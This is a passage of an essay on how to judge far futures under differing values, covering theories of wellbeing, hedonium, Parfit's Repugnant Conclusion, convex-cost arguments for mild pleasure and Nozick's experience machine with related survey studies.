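# Judging futures with different values: what could be lost, and how the judgement goes wrong

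## What it means to value a future

To value a future is to judge how good or bad it would be, regardless of how likely it is. Philosophers have asked since antiquity what makes a single life go well. Writers on the far future ask a similar question about whole civilisations, thousands or millions of years from now, whose inhabitants may have bodies, minds and aims unlike those of anyone now alive. Some think a future run by very different values could still hold most of what matters, while others think it would be worthless however advanced it looked.

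Two possible versions of the year one million illustrate the dispute, both adapted from *Value is Fragile*, a 2009 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence. In the first, a civilisation of strange beings fills the galaxy. They look nothing like people, trade in goods no human could imagine, and have life stories no human could follow. In the second, a single machine without feelings runs the galaxy, and nobody else exists. It works without waste and makes real scientific discoveries, but no one can enjoy them. Yudkowsky thinks the first is what the future looks like if things go right. He thinks the galaxy in the second might as well not exist, though he admits he does not know whether something without experiences could make discoveries.

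The two futures have the same technology and scale. Likeness to human beings doesn't explain the difference between them either. If anything, the machine is more like us, since a human physicist might follow some of its discoveries but could make nothing of the strange beings' lives. The most obvious difference is that the strange civilisation contains somebody for whom things can go well, but that can't be the whole difference. If the machine had feelings and replayed one highly optimised experience until the end of time, somebody would be there enjoying it, yet Yudkowsky still counts that future as worth almost nothing. A person who thinks that only pleasure matters could call it close to ideal. Explaining this disagreement requires a few terms.

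### Ends and means

Helping people in need is good because it gives them what they need, and that is perhaps good because it brings them pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) argues that such a chain of reasons must end in something of which we can only say "it just is good". That thing has final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. Things that only lead to it have instrumental value, which is usefulness for something else.

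Many authors use "intrinsic value" to mean final value, the value a thing has for its own sake, and this usually causes no confusion. Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argues for keeping the two apart, and Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, set out the difference. Intrinsic value, in the sense that goes back to the philosopher G. E. Moore, depends only on a thing's internal properties, while final value can also depend on other things, such as its history. Someone can treasure a ring for its own sake because it was their grandmother's, and not care about an identical ring in a shop. In the same way, a person might value a distant civilisation for its own sake partly because it descends from ours.

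Most of what makes a future look advanced is instrumental. Wealth is the standard example, used in Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) and elsewhere, and energy and computing power are also instrumental. Moore's method for finding final value was to imagine a thing existing in complete isolation and ask whether its existence would still be good. Factories and power stations that serve nobody do badly on this test, but philosophers disagree more about what does well. The American philosopher William Frankena's long list of candidates includes consciousness, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, love, freedom, adventure and good reputation. Other philosophers would keep only pleasure.

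### What makes a life go well

Wellbeing is what is ultimately good *for* someone. It is one kind of final value, and there may be others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Some people value untouched wilderness in a similar way. Still, arguments about far futures rest mostly on wellbeing, and philosophers usually sort theories of it into three families.

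Hedonism is the view that only the pleasantness or unpleasantness of experience makes a life go well or badly. An evening with friends is good for someone only to the extent that they enjoy it. Jeremy Bentham, the best-known early utilitarian, measured pleasures by how long they last and how intense they are. This implies that a long enough life as a barely sentient oyster, with only faint pleasure, would be better than eighty very fulfilling years as a human. Many people say that no length of oyster life would be better, but some hedonists accept the implication.

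On the objective list view, goods such as knowledge, friendship and achievement also make a life go well, regardless of how much pleasure they bring. The view implies that a man whose friends secretly despise him has a worse life than a man with real friends, even if he never finds out and the two men feel the same. Critics call the view elitist because it implies that some things are good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Defenders can reply that a theory may be both elitist and true, or they can adopt a hybrid view, on which friendship benefits only people who take some pleasure in it.

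Preference satisfaction is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. A woman who wants to write a great novel is better off if she writes one, but not if she is happily deluded that she has. The hard case is a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options and wants most of all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. The view implies that if her desire is informed and she has no neurosis, counting grass is the best life for her. Another objection, which goes back to Aristotle, is that the theory gets the explanation backwards, since people want to write great novels because they think it is worth doing, and wanting to do it doesn't make it worthwhile.

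None of the three covers how to combine many lives into a verdict on a whole population. The simplest proposal is the total view, on which a population's value is the sum of the wellbeing in it. A thousand people at a wellbeing level of 2 (total 2,000) are then a better population than a hundred people at level 10 (total 1,000). *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-run future, also discusses "critical-level" views, which count only wellbeing above some threshold and subtract any shortfall. With a threshold of 3, the thousand people total minus 1,000 and the hundred total plus 700, so the ranking reverses even though nobody's life has changed.

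Those numbers are invented, and no instrument can measure them in a real person. In practice, people use a proxy, a simple measure such as total happiness that stands in for everything they care about. Economists found pleasure hard to measure and harder to compare between people, so they turned to preferences, which can be inferred from choices and priced in money. People can use a proxy like that for a long time without needing to ask what it leaves out.

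### Why the theories agree now and would part later

For most decisions today, it hardly matters which theory of wellbeing is right. Curing a child of malaria spares her pain, gives her and her parents what they want, and lets her go back to school and to her friends. In Forethought's view, this agreement between theories depends on present circumstances. Most help takes the form of health, money or education, which are useful on any theory, and the goods on objective lists mostly please the people who have them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that neither hedonists nor preference theorists think physical health is valuable in itself. Both value it as a means to their own ends, and that agreement will end once everyone has as much health as they can use.

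Scott Alexander's *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018) gives a more general account of why measures that agree in ordinary cases diverge at the extremes. People with strong arms mostly have strong grips, so we can usually call someone "strong" without saying which we mean, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Measures of happiness diverge too. Scandinavian countries rank highest when surveys ask people to rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when they ask about positive emotion, and African countries when they ask how meaningful life is. We can still say that Costa Rica is happier than North Korea without choosing among these measures. Children learn the word "happy" from clear cases, such as a millionaire with a loving family and a prisoner in chronic pain. Several qualities vary together in these cases, so they don't settle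 which one the word refers to.

Alexander thinks people learned morality in the same way, but he comes to doubt that strength is a good enough comparison. The man with the strongest grip still has a strong arm, but a religious believer would see a universe converted into ecstatic nervous tissue as an abomination rather than a near miss. Alexander prefers to compare moral theories to Bay Area train lines that share a track for several stops and then run to opposite ends of the map. The analogy doesn't show how far apart the theories end up, and neither can survey rankings of countries. To see that, one has to consider what somebody who could design minds from scratch should do under each theory.

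*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes what a designer of digital minds could aim for under three theories of well-being. Evolution limited human pleasure, so that hunger regulates how much we enjoy food and boredom dulls most other pleasures. Digital minds could be designed without those limits, so a hedonist would create minds that feel intense pleasure that never fades. A preference theorist has the easier option of creating a mind that wants only that at least fourteen stars exist, or that someone press a particular red button at least once. An objective list theorist would aim for minds with superhuman understanding, and with deeper and more numerous friendships than people can sustain.

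Each of them would think the others had wasted their materials. After one press of the button, the button mind has everything it wants, though it may feel nothing and know almost nothing. Some preference theorists would rule out its desire as unreasonable, as they do a desire to count blades of grass. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could meet this stricter standard too, by giving minds ordinary desires for love or achievement and satisfying them in virtual reality with few resources. The hedonist's design works only if machines can feel, which Shulman and Bostrom assume. The button mind doesn't depend on that assumption if having a preference is only a matter of how a system behaves.

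Being wrong about what makes a life good could lose far more of the value at stake in shaping the future than it does in today's choices. If people fill the future with blissful minds and the objective list view is right, they will have lost almost everything of value. The extreme case is hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. If hedonism is right and people instead fill the future with striving, learning and friendship, they will have lost most of the pleasure that the same resources could have produced.

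### Whether a verdict can be wrong

Moral realists think that somebody who judges the blissful future worthless could simply be wrong. Hassan, in *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, defines realism as the view that there are objective moral facts, meaning that moral judgements can be true or false and at least some are true. Anti-realists deny that there are such facts. On the crudest anti-realist view, one outcome is better than another if and only if the speaker prefers it, so the speaker could almost never be mistaken.

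Most people want to allow more room for their values to change than that, since they remember changing their minds and thinking it an improvement. This is why people appeal to values on reflection, the values a person would hold after long, well-informed thought of a kind that person accepts. The last condition is meant to exclude changes of mind produced by methods the person would reject, such as hypnosis. A realist can use reflection to find out what is good, while for an anti-realist of this sort the outcome of reflection determines what is good by that person's standards.

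Whether moral realism is true affects how much we can hope for from minds unlike ours. If it is true, aliens or machines that thought well enough might arrive at the same values as thoughtful humans, though Forethought warns that the correct view could strike most people as alien and leave them unwilling to act on it. If it is false, there is much less reason to expect agreement, even among humans. Two people who both became utilitarians after reflection would still have to agree on which experiences are best, out of a vast range that nobody has yet had. Reflection may not satisfy even one person. Alexander describes his own principle as following all the train lines at once, so any destination feels wrong once the lines split.

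### Two ways of valuing too narrowly

A valuation of the future can be narrow about goods, treating one good, usually pleasure, as the only one. It can also be narrow about beings, counting only lives that resemble the judge's own. A view can have either fault without the other, though people call both "simplistic" or "parochial". Aristotle had a rich notion of *eudaimonia*, usually translated as "happiness", which centred on virtue and reason, but he thought no animal could have it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word suggested the favour of the gods, and it would not have occurred to most Greeks that gods might care about non-humans. Bentham's hedonism counts every creature that feels, including the oyster, but considers only their pleasure and pain.

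A measure of value can be too thin, leaving out much of what matters, or too closely based on human lives to be fair to other minds. Fixing one fault tends to worsen the other. Someone who finds pleasure too thin a measure will add other things found in good human lives, such as self-expression, honour or esteem. But a contented octopus lacks these things, as does a digital mind with no use for a reputation. Someone who wants to be fair to the octopus will remove items until only what any mind could have remains, which is likely to be pleasure or the satisfaction of wants. A designer of minds could maximise either of these while leaving out everything else.

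One response is to let the theory of wellbeing vary with the kind of being, as some philosophers do for children and adults or for humans and other animals. Most philosophers prefer a single theory for everyone. A varying theory must also explain how the value of a good octopus life compares with that of a good human one, and a choice between futures may depend on that comparison.

Yudkowsky imagines a critic who calls his values provincial and would happily give the galaxy to creatures nothing like us. He replies that the critic is picturing creatures who are conscious, take an interest in their own goals, learn and choose, and that these requirements are also human values, so familiar that the critic has stopped noticing them. This seems right about where the standard comes from, but it shows little about which beings the standard can cover, because a value that only humans hold can still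 be about any creature. It also doesn't establish value fragility, the further claim that a future strongly optimised for slightly different values will be worth little by one's own.

### Judging a future good and working for it

A person can judge that a future would be good and do nothing to bring it about. Philosophers called externalists think someone may sincerely believe in a duty to give to charity and have no motivation to give. Internalists hold that a real moral belief always carries some motivation. Forethought suggests they can explain the failure to give by supposing that people avoid lectures about charity because they suspect the lectures would motivate them to give.

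It also matters what a person's motivation is directed at. Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on after learning that something else was better, she is motivated by helping the poor. If she would switch, she is motivated by the good *de dicto*, meaning that she wants whatever is in fact best. Forethought suspects that few people are like this. Someone buying a partner's birthday present may strongly suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection they would spend the money on a stranger, and still buy the present. People's praise for a utopia is therefore good evidence of what they judge to be good but much weaker evidence of what they would work for, so psychologists' studies of motivation are a separate source of evidence.

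Philosophers, forum writers and psychologists already use the following eight cases to test such judgements. Each case challenges a narrow view of what makes a future valuable or the link between judging and acting. Six concern what a good future would contain and how people who disagree about that might share one. The other two concern what moves people to act. They are the world that ends soon after our own deaths and the utopias that people admire but do not work for.

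## A universe filled with pleasure and nothing else

Imagine a civilisation that can build minds to any design and has the energy of many galaxies to run them. Its members are hedonists who accept the total view, and they think nothing matters except wellbeing. Their best plan is to find the arrangement of matter that yields the most pleasure per unit of energy and then make as much of it as they can.

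Hedonium is whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure for the energy it uses. It might turn out to be happy people, but that would be quite a coincidence, because human brains evolved to keep bodies alive long enough to reproduce, and feeling good is a small part of what they do. If something simpler produces the same pleasure with less energy, then a civilisation that values only pleasure should regard happy people as a waste of materials and replace them, including its own members. It would end up copying hedonium everywhere until the energy ran out.

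The argument has four premises: hedonism, the total view, the claim that only wellbeing matters, and the empirical claim that lives like ours don't produce the most pleasure per unit of resources. Few people like the conclusion, but they disagree about which premise to reject.

### Where the idea comes from

Carl Shulman coined the word "hedonium" in *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* (2012), a blog post about how hedonists should value the colonisation of space. The Sun puts out far more energy than life on Earth uses, and animal nervous systems account for only part of that use. Efficient computers could run copies of those nervous systems with much less energy, and programmers could trim the software to the features that matter for pleasure. If a civilisation spread across the galaxy and used even a modest share of its resources this way, all the joys and pains of life on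 Earth would add almost nothing to the hedonist's total.

Shulman also named the opposite substance, dolorium, which produces as much pain as possible. His default guess was that a joule produces as much pleasure in hedonium as pain in dolorium. Pain may be stronger than pleasure in animals, because an animal loses far more offspring from a deadly injury than it gains from one mating, but a designer of hedonium doesn't have to copy that imbalance. If the guess is right, a future with moderately more hedonium than dolorium is good by hedonist standards, and even weak benevolence might be enough to bring it about.

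Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, imagined an AI with hedonism as its final goal and described how it would economise. It might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry and leave out memory, sensory perception, planning and language. It might simulate minds coarsely, look up the results of common computations in a table instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of the same machinery. Each saving is harmless according to the AI's own definition of pleasure, so a great deal depends on whether that definition is right. (Some writers prefer the word "utilitronium", which, as the EA Forum's *Hedonium* explains, can also cover matter optimised for something other than pleasure, such as satisfied preferences.)

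### Why someone might accept it

As Pummer (2017) points out, most people who believe in several basic goods count pleasure among them, so they disagree with hedonists only over whether it is the only one. Rawlette, in *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, treats the goodness of pleasure as something we can observe. It is harder to say that we observe the goodness of achievement or knowledge, and a hedonist can explain why we care about those by saying that they usually please us or lead to things that do.

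Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, defines hedonism as the view that two beings who feel the same pleasures and pains over their lives must be equally well off. On this view, a novelist would be no better off than a circuit with no memory that felt the same pleasures and pains. Someone who disagrees has to explain why this isn't just a prejudice in favour of creatures like ourselves, similar to the one that has led many people to dismiss the pain of animals.

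In *Utilitronium Shockwaves vs. Gradients of Bliss* (2019), David Pearce, a philosopher who wants to abolish suffering through biotechnology, tries to explain why the prospect still leaves almost everyone unmoved. He suggests that people dread losing themselves, because the bliss wouldn't seem to be theirs if their matter were turned into hedonium. But people don't complain about losing their sense of self during orgasm, and they rarely wish it were shorter. He asks whether anyone should want a far more intense bliss to stop if it could go on indefinitely. Classical utilitarians seem obliged to launch self-replicating probes that spread hedonium at close to the speed of light, which he calls a "utilitronium shockwave". They would not be excused even if the technology were centuries away, because a utilitarian can't give pleasure less weight for coming later.

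The comparison with orgasm is weaker than it looks, because people who lose themselves for a minute expect to come back, remember it and get on with their lives. Hedonium would never want its bliss to stop, but it may be unable to want anything, so we can infer little from its lack of complaints.

Pearce himself hopes for life animated by "gradients of bliss". Such minds would feel better or worse as things went well or badly, but even their low points could be richer than the best moments people have now. They could stay intelligent, since intelligence depends on responding differently to good and bad news, and they could look after the universe they live in. Uniform bliss isn't about anything, and he thinks the prospect can motivate only the rare person who loves simple systems. These reasons are mostly practical, though, and a hedonist with reliable machines to maintain the universe could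 set them aside.

Pearce also predicts that most people wouldn't care if they heard that some rock on the far side of the moon had become hedonium. If so, much of the horror at a hedonium universe comes from what the hedonium would replace. But this indifference is also awkward for hedonists. On their view, the rock would now be one of the most valuable objects in the solar system, while most people would apparently think its value had barely changed.

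### What would be missing

Critics often complain that a universe of hedonium contains no *lives*. Nobody in it has a past, a plan or a friend. A designer might simulate the moment when a mountaineer reaches the summit and run it on a loop, without simulating the climb. Critics who think pleasure counts only as part of somebody's life reject hedonism, because on their view two beings can feel exactly the same and differ in wellbeing. They then have to say how much of a life a being needs for its pleasure to count. If pleasure is worthless without memories and plans around it, then the pleasure of a newborn baby or a fish may be worthless, which most of them would not want to accept.

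Others object that this universe would lack knowledge, achievement and love. Objective list theorists count these as parts of wellbeing, and so reject hedonism. A hedonist about wellbeing can also think that great art or scientific understanding is valuable for its own sake without being good *for* anyone, and so deny that only wellbeing matters.

But adding other goods to the list doesn't by itself rule out hedonium. Suppose a unit of knowledge is worth a hundred times as much as a unit of pleasure, and the same energy can produce either one unit of knowledge or a thousand units of pleasure. Using the energy for pleasure yields ten times the value, and this is true of every further batch of energy. A pluralist who simply adds up the goods will therefore fill the universe with hedonium too, as long as pleasure takes little enough energy to produce. To avoid this, they need to say that pleasure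 is worth less and less as it accumulates, or that it is worth little without other goods.

Hedonism would face this problem even if a hedonium universe were impossible. Some hedonists may hope that it is, because pleasure may require consciousness, and consciousness may require a sense of time, desires and changing beliefs. The most efficient way to produce pleasure would then be to create minds quite like ours. Nobody knows enough about consciousness to rule this out, but the philosopher Derek Parfit explains why it wouldn't help the theory in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (2004, first published in 1986). People who think that only preventing suffering matters must accept that it would be best to destroy all life on Earth painlessly. They can't defend their view by adding that we are unable to do this, since on their view we should regret being unable to. In the same way, anyone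 who thinks that a hedonium universe would be terrible if it were possible already thinks that something besides the sum of pleasure matters.

Knutsson (2017), replying to Shulman, doubts that there is a sum to maximise. He compares asking whether a joule produces more pleasure than pain to asking whether it produces more fear than pride. Nobody has said what the units are. One proposal is to count just noticeable differences, the smallest changes in pleasure that someone can detect. But an engineer who optimised for those might produce a machine that registers a huge number of tiny steps without seeming to enjoy itself more than a person does. That would be a case of extremal Goodhart, in which a proxy tracks the real goal in ordinary cases but not at the extremes. The total view needs quantities that add up, so a hedonist who can't supply them has no argument for filling the universe.

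### Oysters, muzak and potatoes

Philosophers worried about low-grade pleasures long before anyone wrote about hedonium. Roger Crisp imagined an oyster whose faintly pleasant life is so long that it outweighs eighty rich human years. In one version, the human is the composer Joseph Haydn.

In the nineteenth century John Stuart Mill, himself a hedonist, tried to avoid this problem by arguing that some pleasures, such as those of the intellect, are better in quality than the ones we share with pigs, and not just greater in amount. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick replied that every comparison of quality must come down to quantity. If Haydn's pleasures are better because they are more pleasant, a long enough oyster life would still be better than his. If they are better for some other reason, such as the understanding they involve, then something besides pleasantness makes lives go well, and Mill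 has given up hedonism.

Parfit thinks it is a mistake to measure all pleasures on one scale. He imagines choosing between the Century of Ecstasy, a hundred years of extremely high quality, and the Drab Eternity, an endless life in which nothing is bad but the only good things are muzak and potatoes. If each ecstatic year is worth a thousand drab ones, the drab life becomes worth more after a hundred thousand years. He would still choose the century, because he thinks no amount of the lesser good could be as good for him.

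The same choice arises between populations. In Parfit's world Z, an enormous number of people have lives of muzak and potatoes that are only just worth living. The total view implies that a large enough Z is better than ten billion people with wonderful lives, just as the greatest mass of milk might be in a vast heap of bottles that each hold one drop. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. His tentative answer was perfectionism, the view that a change can be for the worse if it destroys one of the best things in life, even when it brings large net benefits. He pictures a series of changes that each benefit people overall but destroy first Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice and then Verona. A perfectionist would reject the first change because it destroys Mozart's music. This contradicts the total view, and it also counts against hedonium, which would lack Mozart's music too.

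Parfit acknowledged a problem with this answer. The quality of music declines fairly gradually from Mozart through Haydn to muzak, so it is hard to say at what point more of the slightly worse music can no longer make up for losing the slightly better music. At times the view seemed "crazy" to him. Hedonists can instead accept the conclusions about Z and the oyster, and say that our intuitions are unreliable here because nobody can really imagine a million years or a trillion people. They can add that some readers picture the people in Z as bored and lonely, although Parfit stipulates that their lives contain nothing bad.

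Hedonists can also deny that hedonium is like an oyster. The oyster's pleasure is faint, but people usually picture hedonium as bliss beyond anything a human has felt, which is more like the Century of Ecstasy. The philosopher Robert Nozick had imagined a "utility monster" who gains more happiness from any resources than everyone else would lose by giving them up, so that utilitarians should sacrifice us all to it. Parfit replied in his essay that we can't imagine, even dimly, a life millions of times as much worth living as ours, and that we can't test a moral principle on a case we can't imagine. A hedonist could say the same about hedonium, if its pleasures would be that intense.

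### Why hedonium might be mediocre

The pleasures in such a universe might be mild rather than intense. A hedonist wants the largest sum of pleasure, and Knutsson notes that a sum can be large because each pleasure is intense or because there are many mild ones. In *The potatium shockwave*, Trammell (2019) argues that a hedonist should often prefer the mild ones. His argument relies on convex costs, meaning that each further step up in intensity takes more resources than the step before.

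A simple formula shows how this works. Let u be the amount of pleasure in one experience and c(u) the resources it takes to produce. A budget of R pays for R/c(u) experiences, so the total pleasure is R × u/c(u), and the hedonist should choose whatever u makes u/c(u) largest. Suppose that c(u) = 1 + u², where the 1 is the fixed cost of having a mind there at all and u² is the cost of making it feel something. A budget of 1,000 then gives:

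| Intensity (u) | Cost of each experience | Number of experiences | Total pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.01 | 990 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 800 | 400 |
| 1 | 2 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 5 | 200 | 400 |
| 10 | 101 | 9.9 | 99 |

The total peaks at u = 1. (The derivative of u/(1 + u²) is (1 − u²)/(1 + u²)², which is positive below 1, zero at 1 and negative above it.) Designers who can reach an intensity of 10 shouldn't, because an experience ten times as intense takes about fifty times the resources.

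The answer depends on how the resources a mind needs increase with the intensity of its pleasure. If the fixed amount is F instead of 1, the best intensity is the square root of F. Designers should therefore make minds feel very little if the fixed amount is very small, which gives something close to world Z, and a lot if it is large. Parfit similarly argued that, in practice, the greatest total wouldn't come from people at the level where life begins to be worth living, because it takes many resources just to bring someone to that level. If the resources needed beyond the fixed amount rise only in proportion to intensity, as in c(u) = 1 + u, then u/c(u) keeps growing and designers should aim for the most intense bliss they can get. Nobody knows what the curve looks like for artificial pleasures. An intensity of 1 is "mediocre" relative to what the designers could achieve, but it could still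 be far above anything humans feel.

Trammell adds that the best strategy depends on how much time the robots have. If they can spread forever, they do better to settle for modest pleasures on each planet and put the rest of their effort into reaching more planets. With a finite time horizon, expansion has diminishing returns, because a planet reached late has little time left to produce anything. It then generally makes sense to spend more on the planets they already hold and raise the level of pleasure there.

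If the optimum turns out to be mild pleasure, hedonists can no longer defend hedonium by saying that it is beyond our imagination. We can imagine mild pleasures, and a universe full of them is open to the same objection as Z.

### Whether a second copy adds anything

The civilisation plans to produce the best experience, whatever that is, again and again. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, call a view additive if it can represent the value of a world as a sum of values that each being or thing contributes independently. The total view is additive, so it values the trillionth copy of a blissful moment exactly as much as the first. People who think the trillionth copy adds little or nothing reject the total view, but they can still be hedonists, since someone could think that pleasure is the only good and also want a variety of it.

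William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the effective altruism movement, finds the arguments for adding up wellbeing fairly strong but has become troubled by their implications. He develops an alternative in Forethought's *The Saturation View*. Value still depends on welfare in this view, but it stops accumulating once enough similar lives exist, according to the summary in Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents*. Trillions of copies of one highly optimised life would therefore no longer make the best future.

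A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected that this view makes your wellbeing matter less if other people have already had the same type. Wellbeing would be good because it makes the world's pleasures more diverse, and no longer for the sake of whoever has it. The objection is especially hard to answer if the view also covers pain. If two people suffer exactly the same agony, it seems wrong to say that the second person's matters less because of the first's. A defender could treat pleasure and pain differently, but would have to explain why. The view may also rule out less than it seems to, because a designer could give each mind a slightly different kind of bliss. Whether this would work depends on how different two experiences must be before they stop counting as similar.

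It is also unclear how many experiences a hedonium universe would contain. Bostrom's AI might save energy by running many minds on mostly shared machinery. If a million blissful minds depend on nearly the same computation, there may be a million pleasures or only one. Someone who thinks there is only one can accept the total view and still deny that this kind of copying adds value.

### What people ask for when they can choose

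Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, tested the common assumption that people want as much as possible of anything good. They asked 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then 5,650 people in 27, how much of various goods they would choose for their own lives. For happiness, the scale ran from 0 ("only sadness, no happiness ever") to 100 ("only happiness, no sadness ever"). For pleasure, 100 meant continuous pleasure.

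The answers clustered around 70 to 80 per cent of the maximum. In the first study, fewer than one in ten people chose 100 for happiness, while more than a third did for health. Even when asked to imagine having a pill for eternal youth, the median person in that study wanted to live to 120, and only 29 per cent wanted to live forever. Ideals were lower in places where traditions such as Buddhism, Confucianism and Hinduism have been most influential. In the first study, they averaged about 74 in those places and 80 elsewhere.

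Some of this could come from people's reluctance to pick the end of a scale. Hornsey and colleagues point out that people also set limits when they wrote in their own figures for IQ and lifespan. They add that participants in Indonesia and the Philippines chose relatively high levels, which a general Asian preference for the middle of the scale wouldn't predict. But this second point concerns differences between cultures, so it doesn't show that people everywhere would have stopped at 75 on a different kind of scale.

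The study makes it hard to claim that most people's idea of a perfect life is uninterrupted happiness, but it is weaker evidence about final value. A hedonist can reply that people chose 75 because they think a little sadness makes later happiness sweeter, or because they expect constant pleasure to become dull. Both reasons are about the means to pleasure, and neither applies to hedonium, whose pleasure never dulls. Other participants may have thought it would be wrong to feel happy at a friend's funeral, which is not a hedonist reason. The ratings don't separate these groups. These questions were also only about the participants' own lives. A further set asked about ideals for society, including equality, creativity and crime, but not happiness, so participants couldn't say how much happiness they wanted the world to contain.

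### Whether a hedonist would build it

Some critics of hedonism aren't very worried about actual hedonists, because they expect that hedonists who know they might be wrong about ethics wouldn't trade a world of rich, happy lives for hedonium. They may well be right, but this concedes most of the objection. If doubt about hedonism holds them back, then hedonism on its own still implies that the trade is right, and a hedonist who grows more confident has less reason to hesitate. The AI that Bostrom imagined wouldn't hesitate at all, because its goal is pleasure.

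A compromise might require hedonists to give up very little. Pearce suggests leaving an island of intelligent minds in a universe that is otherwise all hedonium. Bostrom has a similar proposal, which Häggström (2014) quotes and criticises in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. The proposal is to set aside the Milky Way as a preserve where humans and animals could flourish for billions of years, and to fill the other hundred billion galaxies with pleasure. Bostrom supposes for the sake of argument that hedonistic utilitarianism is the true morality, and says he would be inclined to choose the preserve anyway. He thinks this is consistent with placing great weight on morality, because only a tiny fraction of the possible pleasure would be lost.

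Häggström, a mathematician, thinks someone who chose the preserve couldn't also claim to give morality much weight. The other galaxies are the same either way, so the choice affects only the Milky Way, where perhaps 10²⁴ beings would thrive instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones. If hedonistic utilitarianism is true, choosing the preserve is many orders of magnitude worse than anything anyone has done on Earth. Pointing to the other galaxies seems to him like excusing a murder because seven billion people are still alive. He admits that he shares Bostrom's preference for the preserve and doesn't know what he would do.

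## Lives spent inside an experience machine

A universe of hedonium would contain no novels, friendships or discoveries. A designer could partly answer that objection by giving its minds the experience of writing, loving and discovering, though nobody would actually do any of these things. Whether this would be an improvement depends on what people want from writing, love and discovery besides the experience. Philosophers usually approach that question through the experience machine, which Robert Nozick imagined in the 1970s.

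### Nozick's machine

Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, supposes that neuropsychologists can stimulate your brain so that you think and feel you are writing a great novel or making a friend, while you float in a tank. You pick two years of experiences from a large library, then come out briefly to pick the next two. While you're inside, you think it is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs you to stay out and look after them. In Nozick's 1989 version, the choice is for the rest of your life, and friendly beings from another galaxy provide the machines.

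Nozick expects you to refuse, for three reasons. People want to do certain things, not just feel as if they had done them. They also want to be a certain sort of person, and he thinks someone who has floated in a tank for years is neither brave nor cowardly, neither kind nor unkind. The machine also confines them to a human-made world, with no contact with anything deeper. He then imagines further machines to fill these gaps. A transformation machine would turn you into the sort of person you'd like to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that you would have produced yourself. He still finds these disturbing, because the machines would be living our lives for us.

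Nozick thinks we want contact with reality, which includes exploring the world, responding to it and changing it, as well as having true beliefs about it. Few parents would wish their child a contented life that rested on deceptions, even if the child never found out. Nozick adds that this contact is valuable whether or not we want it, so he is proposing it as a final value, not just pointing out that the machine would frustrate a preference many people have.

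Philosophers have mostly used the case against hedonism about wellbeing. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. You would have more pleasure over your life inside the machine than outside it.
2. If hedonism is true, the machine would therefore be better for you.
3. Most reasonable people who understand the case judge that it would not be better for them.
4. The best explanation of their judgement is that contact with reality is good for people for its own sake.
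5. So hedonism is probably false.

Step 4 appeals to the best explanation because most people preferring something doesn't prove that it is valuable. *The Experience Machine*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that most people value wealth, but people who don't aren't necessarily mistaken. For decades, philosophers treated the argument as close to conclusive without checking whether people do refuse to enter the machine, or why. Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, reject both step 3 and step 4. They say that most people stop preferring reality once distractions are removed from the story, and that changes which shouldn't matter to the argument greatly affect people's answers.

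### Attachment to reality or to the life one has

People who refuse the machine may just have a "status quo bias", an irrational preference for things staying the same. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes a study in which researchers gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar at random, and only about a tenth accepted an offer to swap. If the same bias explains why people refuse Nozick's machine, people who learn that they are already in a machine should be reluctant to leave it.

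The philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked undergraduates who hadn't studied philosophy to imagine learning that their brains had been plugged into an experience machine by mistake, and that their whole lives so far had been a computer program. He then asked whether they wanted to be unplugged. The Chronicle of Higher Education reported that 46 per cent wanted to stay plugged in when they were told nothing about their lives outside. The figure was 50 per cent when they were told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and 87 per cent when they were told they were really in a maximum-security prison.

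De Brigard concluded that people value the life they are used to, whether or not it is virtual. We can't learn much from the prison version, since Nozick wasn't asking whether the machine beats a terrible life. The Monaco version is more surprising, but De Brigard had only 24 students in each group, so the difference between 46 and 50 per cent is one person. The bias towards a familiar life also favoured staying in the machine, and about half of these students still chose to leave.

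In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Weijers tried to build a version of the scenario in which neither option is the status quo. He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, only 16 per cent would plug in. Another group of about 80 read about a stranger called Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one for good, and he won't remember choosing. Asked what would be best for Boris himself, about 55 per cent picked the machine.

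That is a difference of roughly 40 percentage points, but the status quo may explain only part of it. In *There's No Place Like Home* (2019), Weijers attributes 16 points to removing irrelevant details from Nozick's story, 12 to choosing for a stranger instead of oneself, and 12 to Boris's half-and-half history. Choosing for a stranger may also weaken the preference for the life one already has, so the status quo could account for 12 to 24 points. Weijers had found a similar effect a year earlier, when 60 per cent of 124 students chose the machine for a Boris with the half-and-half history and 48 per cent of 93 chose it for one without. He concludes that the Boris scenario provides no strong evidence for or against theories like hedonism.

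### Losing particular people

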